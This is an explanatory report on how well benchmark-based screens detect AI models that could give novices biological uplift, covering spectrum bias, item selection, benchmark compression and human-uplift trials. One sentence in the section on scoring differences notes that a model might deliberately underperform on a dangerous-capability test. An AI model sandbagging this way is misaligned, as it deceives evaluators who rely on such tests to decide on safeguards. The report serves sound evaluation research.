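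Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, define these terms slightly differently. They call a difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups a spectrum effect, and say it leads to spectrum bias if the likelihood ratios also differ. A doctor who uses the wrong group's ratio will then get the wrong probability of disease.

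They tested this on 1,781 women, who all had a cervical smear and the reference standard, an examination of the cervix followed by a biopsy if anything looked abnormal. Some had come for routine screening, and others had been referred because of an earlier abnormal smear.

| Group | Women | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive likelihood ratio | Negative likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
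| Routine screening | 1,320 | 5% | 70% | 94% | 12.3 | 0.32 |
| Referral clinic | 461 | 62% | 93% | 60% | 2.3 | 0.12 |

At the referral clinic, a woman with a positive smear had about a 79% chance of disease. A doctor there who used the ratio from routine screening would have estimated 95%, an error that is spectrum bias as Elie and Coste use the term.

Age was different. It affected sensitivity and specificity, but Elie and Coste found no effect of age on the likelihood ratios after allowing for the clinic and for infection with human papillomavirus. They therefore classed it as an effect without a bias. Strictly speaking, that combination is impossible, because the two likelihood ratios together determine sensitivity and specificity. For example, specificity equals (LR+ − 1) ÷ (LR+ − LR−), where LR+ and LR− are the positive and negative ratios. If sensitivity or specificity changes, at least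 one ratio must change too, so "no bias" can only mean that the change in the ratios was too small to detect or to matter.

Some of the difference between the clinics came from the people reading the smears. In a second round, pathologists read the smears without knowing the women's history or which clinic they came from. The positive ratios moved closer together, to 9.0 for routine screening and 3.9 for the referral clinic, and the clinic no longer had a significant independent effect on the ratios. The original readers were probably more inclined to see disease in a woman who had been referred for it.

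### Studies with two gates

The early work on CEA used a two-gate, or case-control, design, in which researchers recruit patients known to have the disease separately from people known to be free of it. In a one-gate study, researchers recruit everyone by the same criteria, such as having the same symptoms, and find out afterwards who has the disease.

Two-gate studies are convenient, but they tend to leave out difficult cases. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter, warns that their participants' disease status is often more clear-cut than in ordinary practice. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe the two groups as "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". Very sick patients raise sensitivity, and very healthy controls raise specificity. According to Jaeschke and colleagues, "almost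 any test can distinguish the healthy from the severely affected", so this ability is no evidence that a test is useful. Pavlou and colleagues report that researchers still typically use this design for the first validation of medical AI systems.

Leaving out difficult patients could have a similar effect in a single-gate study. Pavlou and colleagues compare studies of ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. One that enrolled every eligible patient in turn found sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 89%. Others that didn't found sensitivity of 100% and specificity of at least 91.8%, possibly because they had left out complex or ambiguous cases.

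To measure how much two-gate designs inflate accuracy, researchers compare studies of the same test that used different designs. They summarise each study's accuracy as a diagnostic odds ratio, which is the positive likelihood ratio divided by the negative one. *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) examined 184 studies of 218 tests. Two-gate studies gave diagnostic odds ratios 3.0 times as high as other studies did, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 4.5. If a test's true sensitivity and specificity were both 80%, a threefold inflation would make both appear to be about 87%.

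In 2006 Rutjes and colleagues did a similar analysis of 487 studies and found inflation by a factor of 4.9, as Pavlou and colleagues report. Lijmer's estimate is the better guide, because only five of the 487 studies compared severe cases with healthy controls, and the 95% interval of 0.6 to 37.3 is compatible with no inflation.

By that standard, the invented uplift screen is an extreme example. Its diagnostic odds ratio is about 25 times as high in the mostly clear group as in the mostly borderline one. A much smaller change in the mix would produce a threefold difference. If the borderline share rose from 10% to about 24%, sensitivity and specificity would fall from 91% to about 85%.

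Sometimes the choice of controls makes only a modest difference. *Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis* reports that a blood test for sepsis had a 90% chance of ranking a random patient with sepsis above a random control in trials that included healthy controls, and an 85% chance in trials that didn't.

Harder controls should matter least when a test detects something that only the disease produces. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of a test that looks for the DNA of the tuberculosis bacterium. Several of the studies had enrolled patients with suspected spinal tuberculosis, which is easy to confuse with other spinal diseases, yet the pooled specificity was 100% against clinical or composite diagnoses. It was 62% against laboratory culture alone, which misses some real cases. Someone with back pain from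 another cause has no more tuberculosis DNA in the spine than a healthy person does. Benchmark scores are more like CEA, because models without uplift can also have moderate or high scores. A two-gate design is therefore more likely to overstate the accuracy of an uplift screen than that of the tuberculosis test.

### Old models, frontier models and new releases

A developer who wants to check a screen needs some models that give uplift and some that don't. The easiest choice is the strongest frontier models for the first group and old, weak models for the second, since few people would dispute which is which. The result is a two-gate study. If these are also the development models, used to choose the questions and the cut-off, the screen will be tuned to tell the two extremes apart.

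The two groups will also differ in many ways besides uplift. The National Academies' *Assessing the Evidence Base for Cancer Screening as New Technologies are Developed* (2020), citing Ransohoff, warns about this in cancer research. If people with cancer differ systematically from the controls in some other way, a test may separate the groups because of that difference, and the result won't replicate elsewhere.

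A screen that flagged every model released after a certain date would have a sensitivity and specificity of 100% in a study of old, weak models and recent, strong ones. In use, it would flag every new release, whether or not the model provided uplift. A set of hard mathematics problems might do almost as well in the same study, because newer models are better at mathematics. So a virology benchmark that separates the two groups may be measuring uplift or only general progress.

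New releases are likely to include many borderline models. Developers mainly need a screen when they can't tell whether a model would help with misuse. They have little need to screen one that is obviously too weak to help anyone, or one they have already decided to put under their strictest safeguards. If each model is only slightly better than the one before, the last model below a threshold and the first one above it will both be close to that threshold.

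The limited public evidence is consistent with this. If the true ratios for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the measured 1.82 and 1.97, the invented screen would flag the models 36% and 48% of the time, respectively.

New models won't always be borderline. A sudden jump in ability could put a model well past the threshold, where it would be easy to flag. Once the best models are far above a threshold, the difficult cases will be smaller or cheaper models approaching it from below.

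It also matters which side of the threshold the borderline models are on. If most models without uplift are borderline but most models with uplift are clear cases, specificity falls to 67% and sensitivity stays at 91%. The developer gets more false alarms, but the negative likelihood ratio is 0.13, so a negative result is still reassuring. If most models with uplift are borderline and most of the others are clear cases, specificity is 91% but sensitivity is only 67%, so the screen misses a third of the models with uplift. The negative likelihood ratio is then 0.36.

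A fair criticism of the earlier cost calculation is that it treated every miss as equally bad, even though a model with a ratio of 2.06 is hardly more dangerous than one with a ratio of 1.94. But with a standard deviation of 0.5, the screen would also miss 16% of models with a true ratio of 2.5, which is well over the line.

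## Do questions chosen on older models still work on new model families?

A model near the threshold is hard to classify even when the screen's questions suit it. A new model family adds another source of error, because questions that separated earlier models well may not separate the new ones. The questions are always chosen using models older than those a developer needs to screen.

### How test designers choose items

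Strong models should pass a good item and weak models should fail it. The simplest measure of this is the item-total correlation, which is the correlation across models between passing the item and scoring well on the rest of the test. For an item marked right or wrong, the formula is

r = (M₁ − M₀) ÷ s × √(p(1 − p))

where M₁ and M₀ are the average scores of the models that pass and fail the item, s is the standard deviation of all the scores, and p is the share of models that pass. Suppose half of the development models pass an item. They average 60% on the rest of the test, the others average 40%, and the standard deviation is 15 points. The correlation is then 20 ÷ 15 × 0.5, or about 0.67. Designers usually drop items whose correlation is close to zero.

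Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, describes the item separately from the models that took it. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model of ability θ passes an item is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises with ability near b. The table compares two invented items of the same difficulty (b = 0).

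| Model's ability (θ) | Sharp item (a = 2) | Blunt item (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 27% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 56% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 82% |
| 4 | 99.97% | 88% |

The sharp item's pass rate differs by 46 points between the two weaker models, while the blunt item's differs by 12, so a designer working with models like these would keep the sharp item.

The item-total correlation also depends on how much the models vary in ability. An item with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty equal to the group's average ability would have a correlation with ability of about 0.6 if the models' abilities had a standard deviation of 2, but about 0.2 if the standard deviation were 0.5. A designer who uses very weak and very strong models, as in a two-gate study, will therefore see high correlations even for items that barely separate models near the threshold.

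In principle, the item parameters a and b don't change with the group of models, but estimating them requires models of varied ability. *ZipBench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) gives a mathematical argument that the estimates become unreliable as the models' scores approach one another. In its experiments, errors were also lowest when the models covered a wide range of scores. For the designer of an uplift screen, a wide range helps in estimating a and b but leaves fewer models near the threshold, where the screen is most likely to fail.

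### Why the best-looking items disappoint

Suppose a designer tries 500 candidate items on ten models, and every item has a true item-total correlation of 0.3. Ten models are too few to measure a correlation well, so some items will look much better than others by luck. If the designer keeps the 25 that look best, their measured correlations will average about 0.8. On new models the average will fall back to 0.3, even if the new models are of the same kind as the old ones. With 100 development models instead of ten, the measured average for the top 25 would be about 0.48.

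Real items differ in quality, so some of the chosen items' advantage will be genuine. If the true correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.2, roughly a fifth of the apparent advantage would be real with ten models, and four-fifths with 100. These figures assume unrelated models. The advantage would be more exaggerated if the models came from only one or two families.

Researchers can check this on real data from benchmark compression, which estimates a model's score on a full benchmark from a small share of its questions, often chosen using earlier models' answers. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) review 119 papers on the subject in *Are We Testing Too Much?* and warn that models from other families, and more capable models, may answer differently enough that the chosen questions become worse at covering the benchmark or telling models apart.

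One compression method, Anchor Points, groups questions that the same models passed and picks one from each group. Ten models can produce only 1,024 patterns of passes and failures, so many different questions share the same one. *Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with ten models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Its estimates of other models' full scores were off by an average of 13.3 percentage points with ten questions and 14.4 with 50, so selecting more questions didn't help. Fifty questions chosen at random gave an error of 3.7 points. Using few models isn't always this damaging. Another method, tinyBenchmarks, which is based on IRT, had an error of 3.4 points with 50 questions.

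The method proposed in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) had a typical error of 0.6 points on a science benchmark for the models used to build it. For new models of the same general kind, its typical error across seven benchmarks was 1.9 points. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ, but random selection did not have a higher error on new models (4.0 points for the original models and 3.5 for the new ones). An evaluator who judges a screen by its performance on the models used to develop it is likely to overestimate its accuracy on new models in the same way.

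### When every model passes

An item with high true discrimination still stops being useful once models become strong enough. In the table of invented items, the sharp item separated the two weaker models well, but its pass rates for the two stronger ones differ by only 0.2 points, compared with 6 points for the blunt item. If the threshold for uplift lay between abilities of 3 and 4, models at those two abilities would have expected scores of 99.8% and 99.97% on a test of 100 sharp items, and no cut-off could reliably separate them.

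IRT measures an item's usefulness at a given ability by its information, a²P(1 − P). The sharp item's information falls from 1 at an ability of 0 to about 0.01 at an ability of 3. The blunt item's information falls only from 0.06 to 0.04 over the same range, so at an ability of 3 it is about four times as informative as the sharp one. Choosing the items that best discriminate among today's models can therefore produce a test that becomes useless more abruptly when stronger models arrive.

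The usual selection procedure discards questions that no development model passes. Such a question has an undefined item-total correlation, because there are no passing models to compare with the failing ones, but it may be one of the few that could separate later models. Bowyer and colleagues' method, for instance, mostly picks questions of medium difficulty.

A test can have a moderate average score and still fail to distinguish between models. If every model passes the same half of the items and fails the rest, they all score 50%, and the test reveals no differences between them. The best models score about 52% on the VCT, which leaves room for improvement, but only item-level results could show how many of its questions still separate new models.

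### Testing the items on a new family

Bowyer and colleagues directly tested whether shortened benchmarks work on new model families, using results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of scores for openly available models. In each of five runs, they removed one family, used 30 models from other families to build short versions of six benchmarks, and predicted the removed family's scores on the full benchmarks. Each short version had 10% of the original questions. The removed families were Qwen (58 or 59 models), Google (20), IBM Granite (19), Meta's Llama (20) and one labelled "o1-ai" (19), which is probably the Chinese developer 01.AI.

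In a separate experiment on seven benchmarks, the short versions were built using only the weaker half of the models and tested on the strongest 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for both experiments. In the "ordinary split" columns, the models used for building and testing came from the same mix.

| Method | Ordinary split, six benchmarks | New family | Ordinary split, seven benchmarks | Weaker half to strongest 30% |
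|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowyer and colleagues' method | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, with regression | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 10.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Anchor Points | 3.4 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| Random questions, averaged | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Random questions, with a correction | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Moving to a new model family made little difference to accuracy. The most accurate method was still Bowyer and colleagues', which picks questions that each help to predict the full score and overlap little with one another. Errors rose most for Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks, but several of the changes in the table are within the margin of error.

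Moving to stronger models was far more damaging. The error of Bowyer and colleagues' method rose sevenfold, and the share of model pairs it misordered rose from about 8% to 24%. With random questions, that share stayed at about 12%. The most accurate method on stronger models was the corrected version of random selection. It uses old models' answers to estimate how the new model would do on the questions it didn't take, then adjusts for the error of those estimates on the questions it did take.

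The results of the two experiments are consistent if ability matters more than family. When Bowyer and colleagues held out Llama, for instance, the remaining families still included models with similar scores, so the training data covered that level of ability. When they trained the method only on the weaker half, the data included no models comparable to the strongest 30%. Even in ordinary use, the method tends to underestimate the best models and overestimate the worst, and Bowyer and colleagues advise against using its question sets for models much better or worse than those it was trained on.

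For an uplift screen, underestimating strong models is more dangerous than overestimating them. Suppose the cut-off on a full test is 60% and a new model would score 65%. If a short version estimates the score at 55%, the screen will miss the model. A frontier developer's new family is often stronger than older models, so the reassuring column on new families is the less relevant one.

### From weaker models to stronger ones

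Huang and colleagues ran a similar test of ZipBench, a compression method that needs results from only six real models. ZipBench combines these models' answers by majority vote to create artificial extra models, then uses IRT to choose the questions. For each benchmark, the researchers used the weakest 75% of the available models to build short versions, then tested these on stronger models. ZipBench's average error was 3.2 points, compared with 3.8 for SubLIME, 3.9 for tinyBenchmarks and 8.7 for Anchor Points. Two versions of SparseEval, which learns to predict full scores from selected answers, had average errors of 14.4 and 27.6 points.

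Huang and colleagues give no error for models of the same strength, so we can't tell from their results how much any method deteriorated on stronger ones. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested the methods without changing the kind of model. With five development models and a fifth of the questions, the two versions of SparseEval were already off by about 12 and 21 points on text benchmarks. Having too few development models therefore probably explains most of SparseEval's error on stronger models.

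Huang and colleagues' comparison also left out random selection. The paper on random selection, which shares several authors with *ZipBench*, included it and found that it did better than ZipBench under every kind of change tested. All methods again used five development models and a fifth of the questions. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

| Method | Weaker to stronger models | New families | Older to newer models |
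|---|---|---|---|
| BestRand | 1.74 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| Random questions | 2.02 | 1.97 | 2.01 |
| ZipBench | 2.43 | 2.16 | 2.15 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 2.46 | 2.20 | 2.27 |
| Anchor Points | 5.63 | 7.26 | 8.23 |
| SparseEval (neural network) | 16.43 | 11.87 | 11.71 |

Random selection transfers well to new model families because it doesn't depend on earlier models' answers. When questions are drawn at random, any model's expected score on them equals its score on the full set. A method that uses earlier models' answers can be more accurate, but only if the patterns in those answers hold for the new models.

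Bowyer and colleagues found that the best selection methods beat random questions on new model families, which appears to conflict with Ling and colleagues' results. The most likely explanation is that Bowyer and colleagues had 30 development models and Ling and colleagues had five. Public trials have measured uplift for only a handful of models, so anyone choosing questions by how well they predict uplift would be closer to Ling and colleagues' situation.

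### Unlucky draws and small differences

A random draw of questions can still be unusually easy or hard. Models share architectures and training data and tend to pass and fail the same questions, so a draw that is easy for one model is usually easy for the others too. *Random Is Almost Enough?* shows that testing more models can't average out this error. In a screen with a fixed cut-off, an unusually easy draw would cause extra false alarms across all models, and an unusually hard one would cause extra misses.

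BestRand, the method proposed in that paper, reduces the risk by drawing 128 random sets of questions and keeping the one on which a few cheap models score closest to their average on a larger pool. It uses the older models' answers only to reject unrepresentative sets, and it was the most accurate method in the table.

Short tests are also unreliable for ranking similar models. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measured how far apart two models' scores on a full benchmark must be for a short test to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, no method of choosing questions reached that rate for models less than 3.5 points apart. With about 250 questions, the required gap was 2 points or less on the larger benchmarks, and choosing questions at random worked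 about as well as the other methods.

Models of the same type are the hardest to rank. Yauney and colleagues studied 32 models with 8 billion parameters each and similar training. A 25-question test couldn't reliably order 51% of the pairs, and even a 1,000-question test couldn't reliably order 21%.

The VCT has 322 questions, a size at which random selection does well. If virology questions behaved like those in the larger general benchmarks, the three-point gap between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 would usually persist on a new set of similar questions. But Yauney and colleagues split their models at random, so they didn't test whether this holds for a new model family.

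None of these experiments measured uplift. They tested whether a subset of a benchmark's questions could reproduce the full score. A short screen that can't reproduce the full score for a new family has little chance of preserving the full test's relationship with uplift, but one that can may still be a poor screen. For example, Bowyer and colleagues' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.91 with full scores in the held-out families. If full scores had a correlation of only 0.5 with uplift, a short test that tracked them this closely would have a correlation of roughly 0.46 with uplift. If the full test stopped predicting uplift in a new family, the short version would fail too, however accurately it reproduced the full score.

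### Equal ability, different answers

A total score can also hide differences between families on individual questions. Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when models of equal ability from two families pass a question at different rates. Educational testers look for it when they suspect a question is unfair to one group of students, for instance because it uses words less familiar to them.

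Suppose model families A and B are equally good at virology, and no model in either family gives uplift. A screen has 100 questions, 20 of which include images. Both families answer 60% of the text questions correctly. On the image questions, A answers 50% correctly and B answers 90% correctly because B is better at reading images.

| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Text questions passed (of 80) | 48 | 48 |
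| Image questions passed (of 20) | 10 | 18 |
| Average total | 58 | 66 |

If the cut-off is 62 and models pass or fail each question independently, the screen would flag about 20% of the models in family A and 80% of those in family B, so its specificity would be about 80% in A and 20% in B. A developer who had validated the screen on family A would badly misread a flag for a model from family B.

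To look for DIF, an evaluator compares models that have similar scores on the other questions. Suppose there are 20 such models in each of two families, and 10 from A and 16 from B pass an image question. The odds of passing are 1 to 1 in A and 4 to 1 in B, so the odds ratio is 4. If the question has an IRT discrimination of 2, its difficulty is about 0.7 lower for B.

Even this large difference is hard to establish with 40 models. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1 to 16, so the families might not differ at all. Assuming 20 closely matched models per family is also optimistic, since four of the five families in Bowyer and colleagues' experiment had only 19 or 20 models of all abilities. Checking all 322 VCT questions at the usual 5% significance level would also produce about 16 false findings on average if no question had DIF.

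DIF doesn't always mean a question is bad. If people need a model to interpret photographs of their laboratory work, family B's skill with images might increase the uplift it gives, and removing the image questions would then make the screen worse. We need evidence about uplift to tell whether the extra skill matters. DIF analysis also can't detect an advantage that applies equally to every question. If one family had memorised part of every answer, its scores on the matching questions would rise too, so its models would look more able.

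The compression experiments are a weak check for DIF because errors on individual questions can cancel out in a total score. Zhang and colleagues compared their own method with tinyBenchmarks on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. With 20 questions, tinyBenchmarks predicted total scores about as accurately as their method did, but it was about 9 percentage points less accurate at predicting whether a model would pass each question.

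### Why the same score can mean different things

Some differences between model families raise a model's score and others lower it, without a matching change in the uplift the model could give. A single change to the cut-off can't correct for both.

Refusals lower a model's score when they count as wrong answers. A model that could answer 50% of the questions but refuses 30% of them, regardless of whether it knows the answer, will score 35%. A model with the same knowledge that never refuses will score 50%. Leaving out the refused questions would restore the first model's score to 50%, but only if its refusals were unrelated to its knowledge. If it mostly refuses the hardest or most sensitive questions, its score on the rest isn't comparable with the other model's score on the full set.

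How a developer should score refusals depends on the decision. To decide whether a model needs safeguards, the developer should measure its abilities without them. If refusals count as failures, the existing safeguards lower the score, and the model then seems not to need safeguards. For a decision about releasing the complete product, refusals are relevant because they affect what users get, but the developer must also consider how dependable they are.

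Access to tools can matter as much as the model itself, as it did when debugging software transformed GPT-4 Turbo's results on a cyberattack benchmark. *Are We Testing Too Much?* recommends using the same prompts, marking and supporting software for full and shortened tests, since changes to these can alter how models compare. But even identical software can put some models at a disadvantage, because developers train models to use tools in particular ways, and a setup designed around one family may bring out less of another's ability. A low score from a new family is more convincing if the evaluator has also tried a setup designed for that family.

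A model might also deliberately underperform on a dangerous-capability test, so that its low score would be no evidence of low ability.

Leaked questions have the opposite effect. Suppose a model would normally score 35%, but its training data included the answers to a fifth of the questions. It would get those right and 35% of the rest, for a total of 48%. A user with a different laboratory problem would not benefit from the memorised answers, so the leak could produce a false alarm. An evaluator can check for leaks by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty and seeing whether one family's score drops much more than the others'.

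Shortcuts are features of a question that let a model find the correct answer without the knowledge the question is meant to test. For example, the correct option might be the longest, or the wrong ones might be carelessly worded. Selecting questions by discrimination can favour those with shortcuts. If stronger models are better at spotting shortcuts, these questions will have high item-total correlations.

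*Are We Testing Too Much?* covers some attempts to repair benchmarks by removing questions whose answers models can guess from the wording of the options. A simple check is to show a model the options without the question. With four options, random guessing should score about 25%. If one family scores 45% on the options alone and another scores 25%, part of any gap between their ordinary scores may come from cues in the wording. The evaluator should repeat the check with each new family, because later models may use patterns that earlier ones did not.

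## Can trials with human participants measure real uplift?

A screen that treats every model family alike could still measure the wrong thing. The obvious way to check is to compare its scores with human-uplift trials. Two trials published in 2026 got very different results, although they tested models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In Active Site's laboratory trial, AI did not significantly change the number of novices who completed the work. In a trial by SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, AI more than tripled novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks.

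### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' practical experience of the techniques involved. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, with objectives but no instructions and nobody to ask for help. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally catch dangerous requests.

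The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the main outcome was completing all three because a person who fails at one can't make a virus from scratch. Participants also did a pipetting warm-up and a task on measuring RNA. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

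| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. The interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates is so wide that AI could have greatly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it.

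The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once, allowing for differences in the tasks' difficulty and the participants' skill. They estimated a 1.42-fold effect of AI on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. It is still the trial's most informative estimate, because it doesn't depend on only nine people.

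There were other signs of a modest benefit. The AI group grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average. The researchers also divided the tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. These results aren't independent evidence, because the same people are counted at every step and anyone who reaches the fifth must have reached the fourth. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells. This difference was statistically significant, but the researchers didn't correct for having made several comparisons.

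The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and never asked participants to combine the stages into one project. But participants had only eight weeks and couldn't study the tasks at home or ask an acquaintance for advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* warns against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

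### Novices at a computer

The Scale AI and SecureBio trial covered eight sets of tasks, with time limits from 90 minutes to 13 hours. It had two groups of novices. Ten people with no science background, whose degrees were in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer coding tasks, usually one each, and stayed in a single condition.

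In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, an uplift ratio of about 3.4. The paper says novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but these figures are odds ratios. Applying the ends of the interval to the same 5% baseline gives uplift ratios of about 2.4 and 5.3.

| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only |
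|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| One coding task from ABC-Bench | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

The exception, Long-Form Virology, is a planning and coding problem with several stages. The researchers gave every participant the research paper that the task was based on, so both groups began with the most useful source. They attribute the exception to this, since participants had to read rather than search for information, which left AI less to add. That is plausible, though the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions. If their explanation is right, AI's advantage on the other tasks came partly from finding information that novices would otherwise struggle to find.

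Ten people are a very small sample of novices, however many questions they answer. Some participants in the trial had also worked on evaluating language models, which few members of the public have done. Participants knew when they were using AI, and the researchers could not rule out that someone in the internet condition had used it secretly. They thought this unlikely because most of those doing the written tasks worked on site for hourly pay, with no bonus for correct answers.

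Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the novices with AI scored 25% and the models alone scored 49%. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many fields, the novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. The paper attributes the novices' higher score to their back-and-forth with the models. This is weak evidence that people add much, because the comparison used only 18 questions and a few participants had found questions from the test posted online in full.

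### Opposite labels for the same models

To serve as a reference standard, a trial has to classify each model as either having the target condition or not. If the condition is at least a twofold uplift for novices, the two studies would classify mid-2025 frontier models as follows.

| What novices must do | Uplift ratio | 95% interval | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete all three core laboratory tasks | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 | Undecided |
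| Complete a typical laboratory task (pooled estimate) | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 | Probably no uplift |
| Answer questions and write code about biology | about 3.4 | about 2.4–5.3 | Uplift |

If the uncertainty in the pooled estimate follows a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13% chance that the true ratio is 2 or more. A developer who needs a yes-or-no answer would record "no uplift" and have about that chance of being wrong, even if the statistical model is sound.

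A screen's apparent accuracy would depend heavily on which of these labels is used. A screen with its cut-off at the average virologist's VCT score would have flagged o3. That flag would be a correct detection if judged by the computer-based trial, but probably a false alarm if judged by the laboratory trial.

The computer-based trial's tasks included VCT questions, so some of the agreement between the trial and the VCT comes from this overlap. A model that answers these questions well will get a high score on the screen, and any novice who copies its answers will do well in the trial.

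Neither study measures the uplift from any single model, because participants in both could switch between models from several developers or compare their answers, as a real attacker might. In the laboratory trial, OpenAI's models produced about 42% of the text, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%. Mixing models makes the trial more realistic, but evaluators cannot use it to check whether o3's benchmark score predicted o3's uplift. The trial lasted eight weeks and cost $1.9 million, and it produced one uplift label for a whole generation of models.

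### Why both results can be right

A novice answering questions at a computer can copy a model's answer, which raises the novice's score if the answer is correct and the novice trusts it. In a laboratory, the novice has to turn the answer into an action, notice when something has gone wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique should look like.

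Novices also have trouble telling good advice from bad. In the computer-based trial, when participants with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. An error like that loses one mark on a question set, but in a laboratory it can waste a week, and one uncorrected error is enough to make the whole sequence of steps fail.

The difficulty of the laboratory tasks also hid any effect AI might have had. When nearly everyone fails a task with or without help, a trial can't show much difference between the groups, a problem statisticians call a floor effect. Active Site's pilot simulations had suggested that 58.5% of the internet group would assemble the DNA, but only 18% did. For all three core tasks, the researchers had planned on success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

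A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Active Site planned for 90% power, but at the success rate it saw in the internet group, the trial's power was about 36% if AI doubled the odds of success and 73% if AI tripled them. Five people in the internet group completed the core tasks, so the AI group would have needed 13, or about 2.6 times the rate, for the difference to be statistically significant.

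A much larger trial could compensate. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. If 30% of the internet group had succeeded, about 30 people in each group would have been enough to detect a doubling. Easier tasks therefore let a smaller trial detect the same relative increase, as long as they still resemble the dangerous ones.

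Tasks can also be too easy. Because 55% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, no model could have shown a twofold uplift on that task. To detect a doubling, a trial needs a task at which well under half of the control group succeeds.

Low success rates had a different effect in the computer-based trial. The internet group scored very low but the AI group did not, so the ratio between their scores was large. On the VCT, AI added about 23 percentage points to a score of 5%, a 5.4-fold increase. Adding the same 23 points to a score of 40% would be less than a 1.6-fold increase. Each participant also answered many questions, while each person in the laboratory trial contributed a single yes or no to the main result.

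Low power can't explain the whole gap, though. The pooled laboratory estimate has an upper limit of 2.62, well below the 3.4 measured at the computer, so AI probably did help less in the laboratory. The step-by-step results are consistent with this. People with AI began more of the tasks and got further through them, but they had lost most of their lead by the end.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a smaller pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a practical task, some with an AI reasoning model and others with only the internet. Active Site's paper lists it among the studies with ten or fewer participants. In a trial with five people in each group, four successes against one wouldn't be statistically significant, so a pilot this small is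 useful mainly for testing the method and observing how people work. The Los Alamos researchers recorded how participants interacted with the AI system, the equipment and one another.

### Did novices lack skill, or did they get bad advice?

One popular explanation of the laboratory result was that novices lacked tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't easily supply. Active Site's original figures for DNA assembly seemed to support this. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the researchers coded 56 of those requests as correct, but only 12 people completed the task. This suggested that most participants had a sound plan but couldn't carry it out in the lab.

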